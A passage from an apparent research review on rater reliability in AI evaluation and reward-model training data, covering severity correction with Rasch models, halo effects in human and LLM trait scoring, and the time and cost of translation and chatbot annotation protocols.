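However, annotators who were careless or had quite different tastes could produce equally low agreement. If carelessness or misunderstanding caused much of the variation, it would be noise after all, though the moderate agreement on overall preferences is some evidence against carelessness.

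A second round of rating could test the reply. Each annotator would see the passages that the others had marked, with their reasons, and endorse or reject each mark. Because people often go along with suggestions, the researchers should mix in sham marks on random passages and some of the annotator's own marks from several weeks earlier, without revealing which are which. If annotators endorsed 90% of their own marks, 85% of one another's and 20% of the sham ones, omission would explain most of the low agreement. If they endorsed only 40% of one another's marks, they would have real differences of opinion.

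Alternatively, annotators could label every sentence as good, bad or neutral, much as Krishna and colleagues had annotators judge every unit of a summary. This would prevent omissions and disagreements over span boundaries, but annotators could no longer pick out a single phrase or object to a paragraph as a whole.

If annotators fail to mark many faults that they would acknowledge, a developer who treats unmarked sentences as approved will reward some of those faults in training.

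### Correcting for severity

Statistical models can remove the part of rater disagreement that comes from differences in severity. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) propose applying the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners have long used for essays, to human ratings of AI outputs. The model separates the quality of an output from the severity of the rater. They also consider centrality, a rater's habit of staying near the middle of the scale.

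In a simple form, the model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − τₖ.

Here Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives score k, θ is the quality of the output, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of getting from score k − 1 to score k. If an output has θ = 1 and the step between two scores has τ = 0, a lenient rater with α = −1 choosing between those scores has log-odds of 2 for the higher one and gives it 88% of the time. A severe rater with α = 1 has log-odds of 0 and gives it 50% of the time. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds a term for each survey question and applies the model to ratings of hate speech, where a severe rater needs more convincing that a comment is hateful.

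Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, researchers can calculate the score an output would have received from a rater of average severity. Bannò and colleagues used such "fair average" scores as their reference. The calculation works only if raters' assignments overlap or are random. If one person rates all the answers from one chatbot and someone else rates all the answers from another, the model cannot separate each rater's severity from the quality of the chatbot they rated.

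In Han and Huang's data, differences in raters' severity accounted for 17.6% of the variance in holistic scores and 9.6% in analytic totals. Correcting for them would raise the reliability of one rater's holistic score from 0.43 to 0.52, and that of an analytic total from 0.41 to 0.45. The correction helps holistic scores more, but about half of the remaining variance in both cases would still be disagreement about particular essays or other error. In the HealthBench data, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, so a severity correction would do very little.

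Language models can differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Adjusting the models' scores to match a small set of human-marked essays cut the worst-case rate of wrongly failed essays from 56% to 10%, but the models still disagreed about individual essays. Averaging repeated scores from one model made the result more stable but no more accurate.

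Differences in judges' severity can also change a ranking if different judges score different systems. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests chatbots as emotional companions, uses three model judges whose severities in English differed by 0.95 points, on scores that averaged 7.67. One chatbot ranked first when each chatbot's score was a plain average from the judges outside its own model family, but correcting for severity moved it to third. For the same reason, a developer who builds preference pairs from different people's ratings should correct for severity first.

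Unlike direct choices between two answers, marked passages need this correction, because some raters mark more faults than others. If raters label every sentence, the Rasch model can estimate how severe each rater is from how many sentences they label bad. The correction is harder to apply to free highlighting, where a rater who marks only three faults may be lenient or may have stopped looking.

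## Halo effects: when the overall impression colours the parts

Separate scores are useful only if raters judge each quality independently. If a rater gives an essay high marks for ideas, organisation and spelling because they like it overall, the three marks measure little more than that overall impression. This can happen even when raters agree well, because two people can share an impression. The problem matters most for analytic scoring and marked passages, since a holistic score is supposed to express an overall impression.

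### True and illusory halo

Kim's *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (2020) traces the idea to Wells, who noticed in 1907 that people rating the literary qualities of American writers tended to judge each quality by the writer's general merit. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920. He described ratings suffused with "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole" (quoted in Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, 2012). An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports his finding that when one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.51 with those for physique.

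Some of that correlation may have been real. Traits that actually go together produce true halo, and a rater who lets one judgement influence another adds illusory halo. Suppose a rater gives the rice answer, which recommends 420 g instead of 450 g, low scores for both accuracy and usefulness. This is true halo, because the wrong quantity also makes the answer less useful. If the rater, annoyed by the mistake, gives the clear layout a low score too, that is illusory halo.

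A correlation between two sets of ratings cannot show whether one judgement influenced the other. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) imagine a football player and a drama student who each rate other men for likability and good looks. The football player values a hearty manner and a muscular build, and the drama student values wit and a lean face. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men tend to be lean, both raters' scores for likability and looks will correlate without either judgement influencing the other.

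Correlations in a dataset of chatbot answers could not prove illusory halo. If annotators' scores for helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.9, the annotators might be letting one score decide the other, or wrong answers might be unhelpful. To find out which, researchers would have to change who gives the scores or change the answers.

Ratings can also fail to reflect real differences in how traits go together. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated what they saw in sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo, the actual correlation between traits. Only extreme differences in true halo reliably changed the correlations between their ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) reviews such problems and suggests that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, partly because nobody had managed to separate true halo from illusory halo.

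The same review questions whether halo always does harm. Kim describes a 1989 meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer, which found that halo was only weakly related to the accuracy of ratings. Halo may even make rankings of overall performance more reliable. But it blurs the differences between a person's strengths and weaknesses, and diagnosing those is the main reason for collecting separate scores.

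Kim also sets out three explanations of halo that Fisicaro and Lance proposed in 1990:

- A general impression influences every separate score. Asking for an overall score first might make this worse.
- One salient quality influences the others, as when a wrong number lowers the score for clarity.
- Raters cannot tell the qualities apart, or the scoring guide defines them badly. The raters in Los Angeles who confused content with organisation had this problem.

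Clearer definitions might therefore help with the last kind of halo but do nothing about a strong first impression.

### One rater for four traits, or four raters

Lai and colleagues at Pearson, an education company, compared trait scores from the same raters with trait scores from different raters, using 2,000 student responses to a seventh-grade expository writing prompt. They published a journal version of the study as *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2015).

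Six groups of 40 raters scored the essays. Four groups each scored a different trait: idea development, organisation, voice, or conventions such as correct grammar. A fifth group scored all four traits, and a sixth gave one holistic score. Every scale ran from 0 to 3. For each essay, the researchers picked two raters at random from every group and added their scores.

| Traits compared | Correlation, separate raters | Correlation, same raters |
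|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

All six correlations were 0.12 to 0.17 higher when the same raters scored both traits. Lai and colleagues estimate that halo may account for 16–24% of the size of the same-rater correlations.

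The four-trait raters' scores for development were closer to their own scores for organisation (0.73) than to the development specialists' scores for the same essays (0.61). Their development scores reflected their general opinion of an essay at least as much as its ideas.

Scoring four traits also made the raters less consistent with one another. The correlation between two raters was lower for every trait, ranging from 0.39 to 0.49 in the group that scored four traits and from 0.47 to 0.55 in the groups that scored one. The rate of exact agreement hardly differed, so checking percentage agreement would not have revealed the problem.

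These reliabilities allow another test, which uses only the four-trait group. Two of its raters correlated at 0.43 on development and 0.48 on organisation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliabilities of the two-rater totals were about 0.60 and 0.65. If raters' errors on the two traits were independent, the totals should correlate at no more than

√(0.60 × 0.65) = 0.62,

even if development and organisation were exactly the same thing. The observed correlation was 0.73. The errors must therefore have been related, so that raters who overrated an essay's development tended to overrate its organisation too.

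Halo could cause this, but so could severity. A harsh rater gives lower scores on every trait. The pair of raters changed from essay to essay, so harsh pairs would have lowered all four scores for some essays and not for others. This would make the traits correlate even if no rater were swayed by an overall impression. Some of the gap between the two columns may come from severity, which researchers could estimate and subtract.

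The researchers also didn't assign raters to groups at random. The raters worked at two scoring centres, and each task was done at only one of them. In the group that scored only development, 85% were under 60, compared with 40% in the four-trait group. The groups were similar in gender and ethnicity, had to meet the same qualifying standard, and had similar rates of agreement between raters. Four different groups supplied the single-trait scores, so one unusual group among them could not explain all six increases, but an unusual four-trait group could.

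### How many qualities remain

Using separate raters did not make the traits look independent. After correcting for measurement error, Lai and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.99 between organisation and voice, 0.87 between development and voice, and 0.82 between development and organisation. The raters' uncorrected scores for organisation and voice correlated at only 0.63, but under the correction, measurement error accounts for nearly all of the gap between that figure and a perfect correlation.

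Conventions scores were somewhat more distinct, with corrected correlations of 0.62 to 0.83 with the other traits. The researchers concluded that the scores supported at best two dimensions, one for conventions and one for everything else, including the holistic score. Even these two correlated at 0.85. The statistical evidence for exactly two was mixed, since a four-trait model did better on one measure of fit, and models with one and two dimensions did about equally well on another. Still, the result fits Carr's argument that command of English deserves its own scale, but gives little support for adding several more.

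The separate-rater correlations may still contain some illusory halo. Someone who scores only development still reads the spelling mistakes. If bad spelling makes most readers think less of a writer's ideas, the development and conventions scores will be correlated even though different people gave them. Using separate raters removes only the halo that comes from impressions peculiar to one person.

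Lai and colleagues found a possible sign of a halo effect. They fitted a model that split each score into a part due to the trait and a part due to the scoring method. As they expected, the scores from the four-trait group had a large common component. But the single-trait scores had one too, and the two components correlated at 0.91. They called this odd and recommended studying whether other aspects of an essay affect raters who are scoring just one trait.

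A simpler explanation is that the common component partly reflected the real overall quality of the essays. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the whole component as halo added by individual raters. In the four-trait group, its variance was four to six times that of any single trait, which seems far too much to be halo alone, given the modest gap between the two columns of correlations.

If chatbot ratings work the same way, which is an inference, shared halo would harm a reward model more than private halo, which mostly cancels out across annotators. If nearly all annotators overrate the accuracy of polished answers, a reward model trained on their accuracy ratings would learn to reward polish.

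### Which score comes first

Lai and colleagues suggested an order to the raters who scored four traits but did not record the order they actually followed. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, varied the order. They used 257 papers by American pupils in grades 6 to 8, from an evaluation by the National Writing Project, a network for teachers of writing. Two raters scored each paper on a six-point scale in each of four conditions: the overall score before six traits, the traits before the overall score, the overall score alone, and the traits alone.

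| Average score | Traits first | Overall first | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Sentence fluency | 3.09 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Every average except the one for conventions was higher when raters scored the traits before giving an overall score. The two traits missing from the table, voice and word choice, followed the same pattern as ideas. When raters gave the overall score first, their overall scores were almost the same as those from raters who gave only an overall score, so Singer and LeMahieu recommend scoring the traits second.

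They also asked eight raters to think aloud. One transcript had two pages of decisions about traits followed by a single sentence about the overall score. A rater who had scored traits first said adding the overall score felt "like icing on the cake". Another, who had given the overall score first, had to remind herself that the two kinds of score did not need to match.

Singer and LeMahieu think experienced teachers look for enough evidence to justify a score and then stop. Going through the traits gives them more chances to find something good, which raises the scores. Scoring conventions involves counting errors, which leaves less room for generosity.

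An important limitation of the experiment is that only six raters scored traits first, compared with 28 who gave the overall score first. The units of analysis were the 257 papers, but six slightly lenient raters could raise an average by 0.2 points. Random assignment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The unchanged scores for conventions are some evidence against general leniency, though raters may have had little room to be lenient on that trait.

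Averages also cannot show how much halo there was. A group of raters could give the right average for every trait while giving each paper nearly the same score on every trait. The advice to score the whole first therefore protects the overall score but may distort the trait scores. Kim points out that the general-impression explanation predicts more halo when raters commit to an overall score before considering the parts. A developer whose form asks for both kinds of score should decide which matters more, or use different raters for each, which costs more.

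Kim's own experiment changed the order of the traits. Four experienced teachers first scored essays by Asian learners of English for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, one trait per session, with at least a week between sessions. Kim had picked essays that were stronger on some traits than on others, and the correlations between the teachers' trait scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.61.

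Twelve newly trained Korean raters then scored 30 of these essays on all four traits. Kim dropped one rater for erratic scoring. The raters scored the traits in the usual order, the reverse order and a random order in different sessions. They saw one trait at a time and could not go back to change a score. In the usual order, the correlations between their trait scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90, much higher than the teachers' on the same essays. The teachers were more experienced and scored traits in separate weeks, so either difference could explain their lower correlations.

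Random order seemed to reduce halo slightly. Kim suggests that placing similar traits next to each other, such as content and organisation, lets the score for one carry over to the next. But the evidence depends on the measure:

| Measure | Usual order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How distinctly raters separated the traits' difficulty (higher suggests less halo) | 4.68 | 4.36 | 6.44 |
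| Average correlation between traits (lower suggests less halo) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Variance among one writer's trait scores (higher suggests less halo) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

On the last measure, the usual order did best. Two of the 11 raters showed signs of halo in all three orders, so differences between people may matter more than the layout of the form. Shuffling the questions takes almost no effort on a computer, which is a better reason to do it than the size of the effect.

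### Length and other surface features

Surface features can influence the overall impression itself. Haswell and Elliot describe a 1977 study by Nold and Freedman in which teachers holistically scored two timed essays from each of 22 first-year Stanford students on a four-point scale. Word count accounted for 20% of the variance in scores (a correlation of about 0.45) and was by far the best single predictor. The more elaborate measures of syntax that researchers then used to track development, such as words per clause unit, did not help predict the scores.

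The teachers were not necessarily biased towards long essays, since a student with more to say usually writes more in a timed test. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the ideas the same. Freedman later used a similar method when she had essays rewritten to be strong or weak in particular ways.

Information from outside a text can change how people judge it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male college students read an essay supposedly written by either an attractive or an unattractive woman. They rated the same essay substantially higher when they believed the writer was attractive, especially if the essay was poor.

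Annotators who compare chatbot answers could make similar mistakes. One example is the tendency, mentioned earlier, to see longer answers as more helpful. Annotators might also take an assertive tone as a sign that a statement is true. Researchers could easily test this by writing a confident and a hedged version of the same answer and asking different people to judge each one.

Trait scores would make the results of such a test easier to interpret. If annotators prefer the confident version overall, they may just like direct answers, and a developer might reasonably train a model to give them. But if they also score it higher for accuracy, though both versions contain the same facts and the hedges are out of place, they have made a mistake, which merely preferring it would not be. Similarly, annotators may want a longer answer, but they would be wrong to score it as more accurate because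 it repeats a fact.

So the separate score helps expose the bias even if it does not prevent it. Removing the bias from training data is harder. A developer who simply penalises length would also penalise useful detail, because longer responses in ordinary data tend to contain more of it.

### Halo in language-model judges

A language model that gives several trait scores in one reply may also base them all on the same overall impression. Sunkavalli tested for this in the 12 models that scored Brazilian practice essays. Each model scored all five of the exam's competencies in a single call.

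Sunkavalli's measure of halo allows for severity, unlike the raw correlations in the Pearson study. Sunkavalli fitted the Rasch model described earlier, with an extra term for the difficulty of each competency, and then calculated residuals, the differences between a judge's actual scores and the model's predictions. If a judge's residuals for different competencies rise and fall together, the scores share something that the model does not explain. The average correlation between residuals was 0.26 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

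At first the language models appeared to show more halo than trained people, whose average was 0.15. However, the people had scored English essays on different traits. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters:

| Essays | Median halo, language models | Halo, two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

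No language model in either set showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. There is therefore no credible evidence that these models show more halo than trained people, but Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. One reason is that Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first. Another is that the measure is unstable. The human raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the Rasch model was fitted to their scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it was fitted to their scores and the language models' together. Difficulties of this kind led to the 1993 call for a moratorium.

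In an exploratory test with six of the cheaper models and 125 essays, scoring each competency in a separate call reduced median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. Halo fell in five of the six models. This is equivalent to having a different person rate each trait. Separate calls keep the model's earlier scores out of its context, but each call still includes the whole essay, which may be why some halo remained.

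### Why a high correlation can mislead

A developer might test whether a judge can score logic by correlating its scores with people's scores for logic. Bannò and colleagues show that a judge can do well on this test without assessing logic at all. Their reference scores came from the 12 raters they had selected for consistency, and in those scores overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.982 with logicality, 0.993 with complexity of language and 0.976 with willingness to communicate. The raters had given the overall score first, so some of this correlation may be illusory halo.

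The team asked GPT-4.1 and two open models to score each quality in a separate prompt, and also to score the essays overall. For GPT-4.1, the overall score was a better match for people's trait scores than its own trait scores were:

| People's scores for | Correlation with GPT-4.1's score for that trait | Correlation with GPT-4.1's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.848 | 0.927 |
| Logicality | 0.810 | 0.921 |
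| Willingness to communicate | 0.340 | 0.910 |

A single human rater showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The rater's correlation for complexity was 0.737 when scoring complexity and 0.763 when scoring the essay overall. Someone who chose a judge by correlation alone would therefore choose one that ignored the trait.

Bannò and colleagues propose comparing each writer's traits with one another instead. They convert each score to standard deviations above or below the average essay, so that all traits share a scale, and then subtract it from the writer's own average across traits. If a writer is one standard deviation above average on nine traits and exactly average on logicality, logicality is 0.9 below the writer's own average. A difference counts as a weakness or a strength if it is unusually large for that trait. A judge that gave each essay the same standardised score on all ten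 traits would find no strengths or weaknesses, however high its correlations.

Neither models nor people did very well on this stricter test. The score, out of 100, combines how many of the flagged traits were correct with how many of the real ones the judge found, giving more weight to the first. Flagging traits at random would score about 12. For weaknesses, GPT-4.1 averaged 34 and a single human rater averaged 31. For strengths, the best model, Llama 3.1, averaged 36 and a single human rater averaged 35. Two human raters together did better on average than any of the models.

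These models are well behind today's best, which may find weaknesses more reliably, but the problem with correlation does not depend on the model. A developer who trains separate reward models for accuracy, clarity and tone could run the same check by testing whether the models' scores identify which of the three is weakest in a given answer.

### Do marked passages avoid the problem?

Marking passages seems to offer some protection against halo effects, because an annotator has to point to particular words. An annotator who dislikes an answer can easily give it a low score for accuracy, but would find it harder to highlight a date as false when all the dates are correct. A developer can also check a highlight against the text, which is impossible with a score alone.

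However, annotators have usually read the whole response before they finish marking it. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators chose between the two responses last, but they could have had a favourite long before that. An early preference might affect which passages they examine closely, whether they count a borderline phrase as a fault, and which reasons they tick. Free highlighting may be especially prone to uneven attention, since annotators don't have to judge every sentence. Labelers who already know that a solution's final answer is wrong may be similarly biased when they judge its steps.

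An experiment by Nisbett and Wilson shows how strong the halo effect can be even when people have the evidence in front of them. Each of 118 students watched one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a strong accent. In one he was warm and respectful towards students, and in the other cold and distrustful. The students rated how much they would like him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

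Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, while the great majority of the second group did not. The researchers also showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, to check whether he simply looked better when he was friendly. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each tape.

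Most of the students who were asked said, mistakenly, that their liking for the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Students who saw the cold interview tended to report the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. An annotator who dislikes an answer and ticks "too wordy" beside one of its paragraphs could be making the same mistake. The annotator would be sincere about the reason, but might have found the same paragraph acceptable in a better answer.

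The same design would work for marked passages. Researchers could write pairs of answers about the Suez Canal that share one identical paragraph. The rest of the answer would be accurate and well organised in one version, and evasive and patronising in the other. Some of the shared paragraphs would be sound, and others would contain an error, such as giving the canal's opening date as 1896. Each annotator would see only one version, assigned at random, and a third group would see the paragraph alone.

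These invented results would indicate a halo effect in both directions:

| What annotators do | Paragraph alone | In the good answer | In the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a sound paragraph as a fault | 10% | 8% | 30% |
| Mark the false date as a fault | 70% | 45% | 72% |

The bottom row would be more worrying for training, because if a good impression hides errors, annotators will miss them most often in the best answers, which are the ones a developer wants the model to imitate. The researchers would need about 350 independent judgements per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%.

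Researchers should choose the shared paragraph carefully, because its quality can depend on the answer around it. If it repeats an earlier point in only one of the answers, it deserves criticism there but not in the other. Dates and calculations are safer to test than style, since a wrong date is an error in both answers.

Two more groups would make the experiment more informative. One would score whole answers for accuracy and clarity, to show whether marking passages produces less halo than scoring traits. The other would mark each sentence before seeing the next, with no going back, as Kim's raters did with traits. If halo were much weaker in that group, developers could consider collecting marks this way. However, some faults become visible only later, as when the last paragraph contradicts the first.

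## Rater time and cost

Money spent on finer feedback could instead buy a larger number of simpler judgements. To compare methods fairly, a developer has to consider what each would achieve on the same budget.

Raters spend time on several things. They read the answer, and often a source document as well. They decide how good it is, which may mean looking up a date. Then they record the decision, and marking passages makes this last step longer. The developer also pays to write guidelines, train raters and check their work. If B is the budget in hours and F is the time spent on set-up and training, the number of answers judged is

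n = (B − F) / (r + j + m + c),

where r, j, m and c are the hours per answer for reading, judging, marking and checking. Marking is a minor expense if r is large, and F can outweigh everything else. With the 80 hours of training that Schipolowski and Böhme gave each rater, a budget of 100 hours would leave one rater 20 hours for work.

### Longer forms and second readers

In *Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks*, Klein, Stecher and colleagues (1998) compared the cost of the two main essay-scoring methods when used on school science tasks. Analytic scoring took much longer than holistic scoring, but readers agreed more on individual answers. Each task had several questions, though, and when the researchers averaged a student's scores over the whole task, holistic scoring was just as reliable. Paying a second reader was not a cost-effective way to make task scores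 more reliable.

The extra effort helped so little because averaging over answers already removes most of the readers' random error. Suppose these errors add a variance of 0.30 to the score for one answer. If the errors are independent, they add 0.03 to the variance of the average over ten answers. A second reader would cut that to 0.015 but double the cost. The British trials of pooled impression marking favoured extra readers partly because candidates often wrote only one essay, so only the readers' marks could be averaged.

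If Klein and colleagues' result carries over from science tasks, quick judgements should be enough for a developer who compares two chatbots on hundreds of prompts. A developer who needs to know what is wrong with one answer can't rely on averaging, so the higher agreement on single answers may be worth paying for.

### Three ways to judge a translation

The best cost data come from machine translation. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition in which raters judge many systems on the same texts, one segment (a sentence or paragraph) at a time. Researchers have used three main protocols:

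- **Direct assessment** is holistic scoring. The rater gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100.
- **Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)** is a detailed form of span-level feedback. The rater marks every error and records its type and severity. A segment usually loses five points for each major error and one for each minor error.
- **Error span annotation (ESA)** combines the two. The rater marks errors as major or minor, without naming their type, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100.

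In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared direct assessment, MQM and error span annotation (ESA) on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. They collected new ESA and MQM annotations and took the direct assessment scores from WMT. They also took a careful set of MQM annotations from WMT to use as the reference.

| | ESA | New MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment (average of raters' medians) | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
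| Hourly pay | Standard | Double |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as the reference | 74 of 78 | 74 of 78 |
| Planted errors that raters marked | 56% | 76% |
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 86% | 78% |

After accounting for pay, an MQM segment cost almost three times as much as an ESA segment. A budget equal to 100 hours at the standard rate would cover roughly 10,600 segments with ESA or 3,700 with MQM. These estimates use median times, which leave out long breaks, so the actual totals would be lower. Both protocols ranked the systems equally well, so ESA was better value for ranking systems.

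ESA is less clearly the better value for collecting error marks. When strings of random words were planted as errors, ESA raters often lowered the score without marking them. That does no harm when the overall score decides the ranking, but a developer who wanted to train on the marks would be missing many of them.

This comparison has no recorded times for direct assessment. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to about ten times as much per segment as direct assessment, partly on the intuition that giving a single number is much faster. The whole-segment scores from direct assessment put fewer pairs of systems in the reference order than ESA did, but on individual segments they correlated with the reference at 0.21, close to the 0.23 and 0.25 of two ESA groups and the 0.19 of the new MQM raters.

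The reference was a set of MQM scores, so a protocol that weighted errors differently would look less accurate even if its raters were careful. Direct assessment placed the human translation in the second group of systems, while the reference put it clearly first. About 60% of the errors the WMT raters marked in that translation concerned fluency and style, which direct assessment may penalise more heavily than MQM does. Some of direct assessment's apparent inaccuracy could therefore come from the difference in weights.

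The evidence on agreement is also mixed. Scores from two groups of raters correlated at 0.48 for ESA and 0.28 for MQM. But the MQM figure compares the new raters with the WMT raters, who used different software and marked over six times as many errors. When raters repeated their work two months later, ESA was more consistent by one correlation measure and MQM by another.

### Who the raters are

The time per segment can depend far more on raters' skill and patience than on whether they use ESA or MQM. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) collected new judgements of English-to-Russian translations from WMT24. One group, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used ESA. The other group, 13 professional translators, used the team's own protocol, RATE, in which raters record the type of each error and its severity from 1 to 5, and give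 separate overall scores for accuracy and fluency.

| | ESA at WMT24 | ESA, new raters | RATE, professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 0.57 minutes | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Distinct groups among the eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The new ESA raters used almost the same form as the WMT raters, but took over four times as long and marked five times as many errors. They spent slightly less time per marked error, about 44 seconds compared with 52. Comparing the protocols by time alone would favor the WMT raters, even though they could barely separate the systems.

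The change from ESA to RATE is harder to interpret because both the form and the raters changed. A RATE segment cost about five times as much as one from the new ESA group, partly because the professional translators earned twice as much per hour. RATE separated one more group of systems than ESA did. It also ranked the human translation third for accuracy, behind two systems, but first for fluency, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

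Adding more ESA readers would not have produced the same separation. When Popov and colleagues had three people annotate every segment, the average scores became more stable, but the number of groups stayed at six. Klein and colleagues found a similar result for second readers. However, more groups are not necessarily more accurate, and Popov's team had no independent ranking to check them against.

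### Several translations on one screen

Raters can save reading time by judging several outputs for the same input together. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and one human translator. Raters saw one to four translations at a time, but still marked errors and scored each translation separately.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated segment | Average gap between two raters' scores (out of 100) | Errors marked per segment |
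|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Rating three translations at a time cut the time by 31% and gave the smallest disagreement. If raters read the source once per screen and then spend a fixed time on each translation, the first two rows imply roughly 45 seconds for the source and 33 for each translation. That predicts 48 seconds per segment with three translations per screen and 44 with four. The actual times were higher, presumably because comparing and scrolling also take time.

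Raters also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once. Showing three at a time cut the time per marked error by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds, so the layout is more efficient for collecting scores than for collecting error marks.

The same two systems came top and the same one came last in all four layouts, but the human translation rose from fifth with one translation on screen to third with three or four. Appearing beside a stronger translation lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. Grouping translations at random spreads that bias across systems.

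### When the reading is already paid for

Highlighting passages seems to add little to the time raters spend on long chatbot answers. CH-Wang and colleagues recorded 419 seconds per pair of responses when annotators only chose a winner, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also highlighted passages and gave reasons.

Marking passages added surprisingly little time. Annotators highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each, so the extra time comes to about 3.5 seconds per highlight. That is too short to select a passage and tick four boxes, so marking probably replaced some of the work that a plain comparison also requires. CH-Wang and colleagues explain that either task required annotators to read a deliberately difficult query and two long responses closely, and to work out their reasons before choosing. Recording those reasons then added little. With only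 four annotators, ordinary differences in speed between sessions could also have hidden some of the extra time.

At these speeds, 100 hours of annotation would buy the following:

| | Plain comparisons | Comparisons with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pair of responses | 419 | 455 |
| Pairs of responses judged | 859 | 791 |
| Disliked passages marked | 0 | about 7,400 |
| Possible preference pairs for training | 859 | about 8,200 |

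The last row counts one preference pair for each comparison and one for each rewritten passage. By this count, marking yields more than nine times as many preference pairs per hour.

CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, because some kinds may be more useful for training than others. Their own method did not train on the direct comparisons. Pairs from one response also share most of their text, so they are unlikely to be as useful as the same number of pairs from different prompts. It is safer to use the table to compare the benefit of marks on 791 pairs with that of 68 additional plain comparisons. Marking is the better choice if a marked pair is at least 9% more useful than a plain one.

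The table leaves out set-up and checking. CH-Wang and colleagues built their list of reasons by having three annotators explain in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 responses, then sorting the explanations into categories. Another project could reuse the list and skip this step. Checking could take longer. A program can test whether a rewrite changed just one passage, but a person would have to judge whether it improved the answer. Checking all 7,400 rewrites would take about 62 hours, assuming 30 seconds each.

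The ratio would probably be different for short responses, but CH-Wang and colleagues tested only long ones. Suppose two short answers take 30 seconds to read and compare, each has one fault, and marking a fault takes ten seconds. Marking then adds 67% to the time. In 100 hours, a developer could collect 12,000 plain comparisons or 7,200 with marks, so the marks would have to help training at least as much as the 4,800 lost comparisons. The translation results also suggest that marking can add substantial time, since adding error types to ESA's simpler marks was associated with a 44% increase in time per segment.

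### Marking less

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having raters mark only the one or two worst faults to save time. Their timings imply that this would save little on long responses. If marking time is proportional to the number of highlights, a pair with two marks per response would take about 433 seconds. The 100 hours would then cover 832 pairs instead of 791, an increase of 5%, but produce 3,300 marked faults instead of 7,400.

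There may be better reasons to limit the number of marks. Raters might agree more on the worst fault than on the fifth worst, and a rater allowed only two marks would not add minor faults just to lengthen the list. The time saved would also matter more on short answers. But with a limit, the absence of a mark would be even weaker evidence that the rater approved of a span.

Judging a random sample of sentences avoids that problem, because the developer knows which sentences the rater considered. In *LongEval*, judging half the units gave scores close to those from judging all of them, but the scores varied more between annotators. Sampling saves judging and marking time but less reading time, since a rater may need to read the whole answer to tell whether a sentence contradicts or repeats another. It is better suited to estimating how often a model makes mistakes than to training on particular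 mistakes, because a sample of half the sentences would miss about half of them.

CH-Wang and colleagues also ask whether annotators could mark one response instead of seeing two. That would remove the comparison but might raise the cost per response, because annotators now read the query and source document once for both responses. The translation experiment with several outputs on screen suggests that sharing this reading saves a good deal of time.

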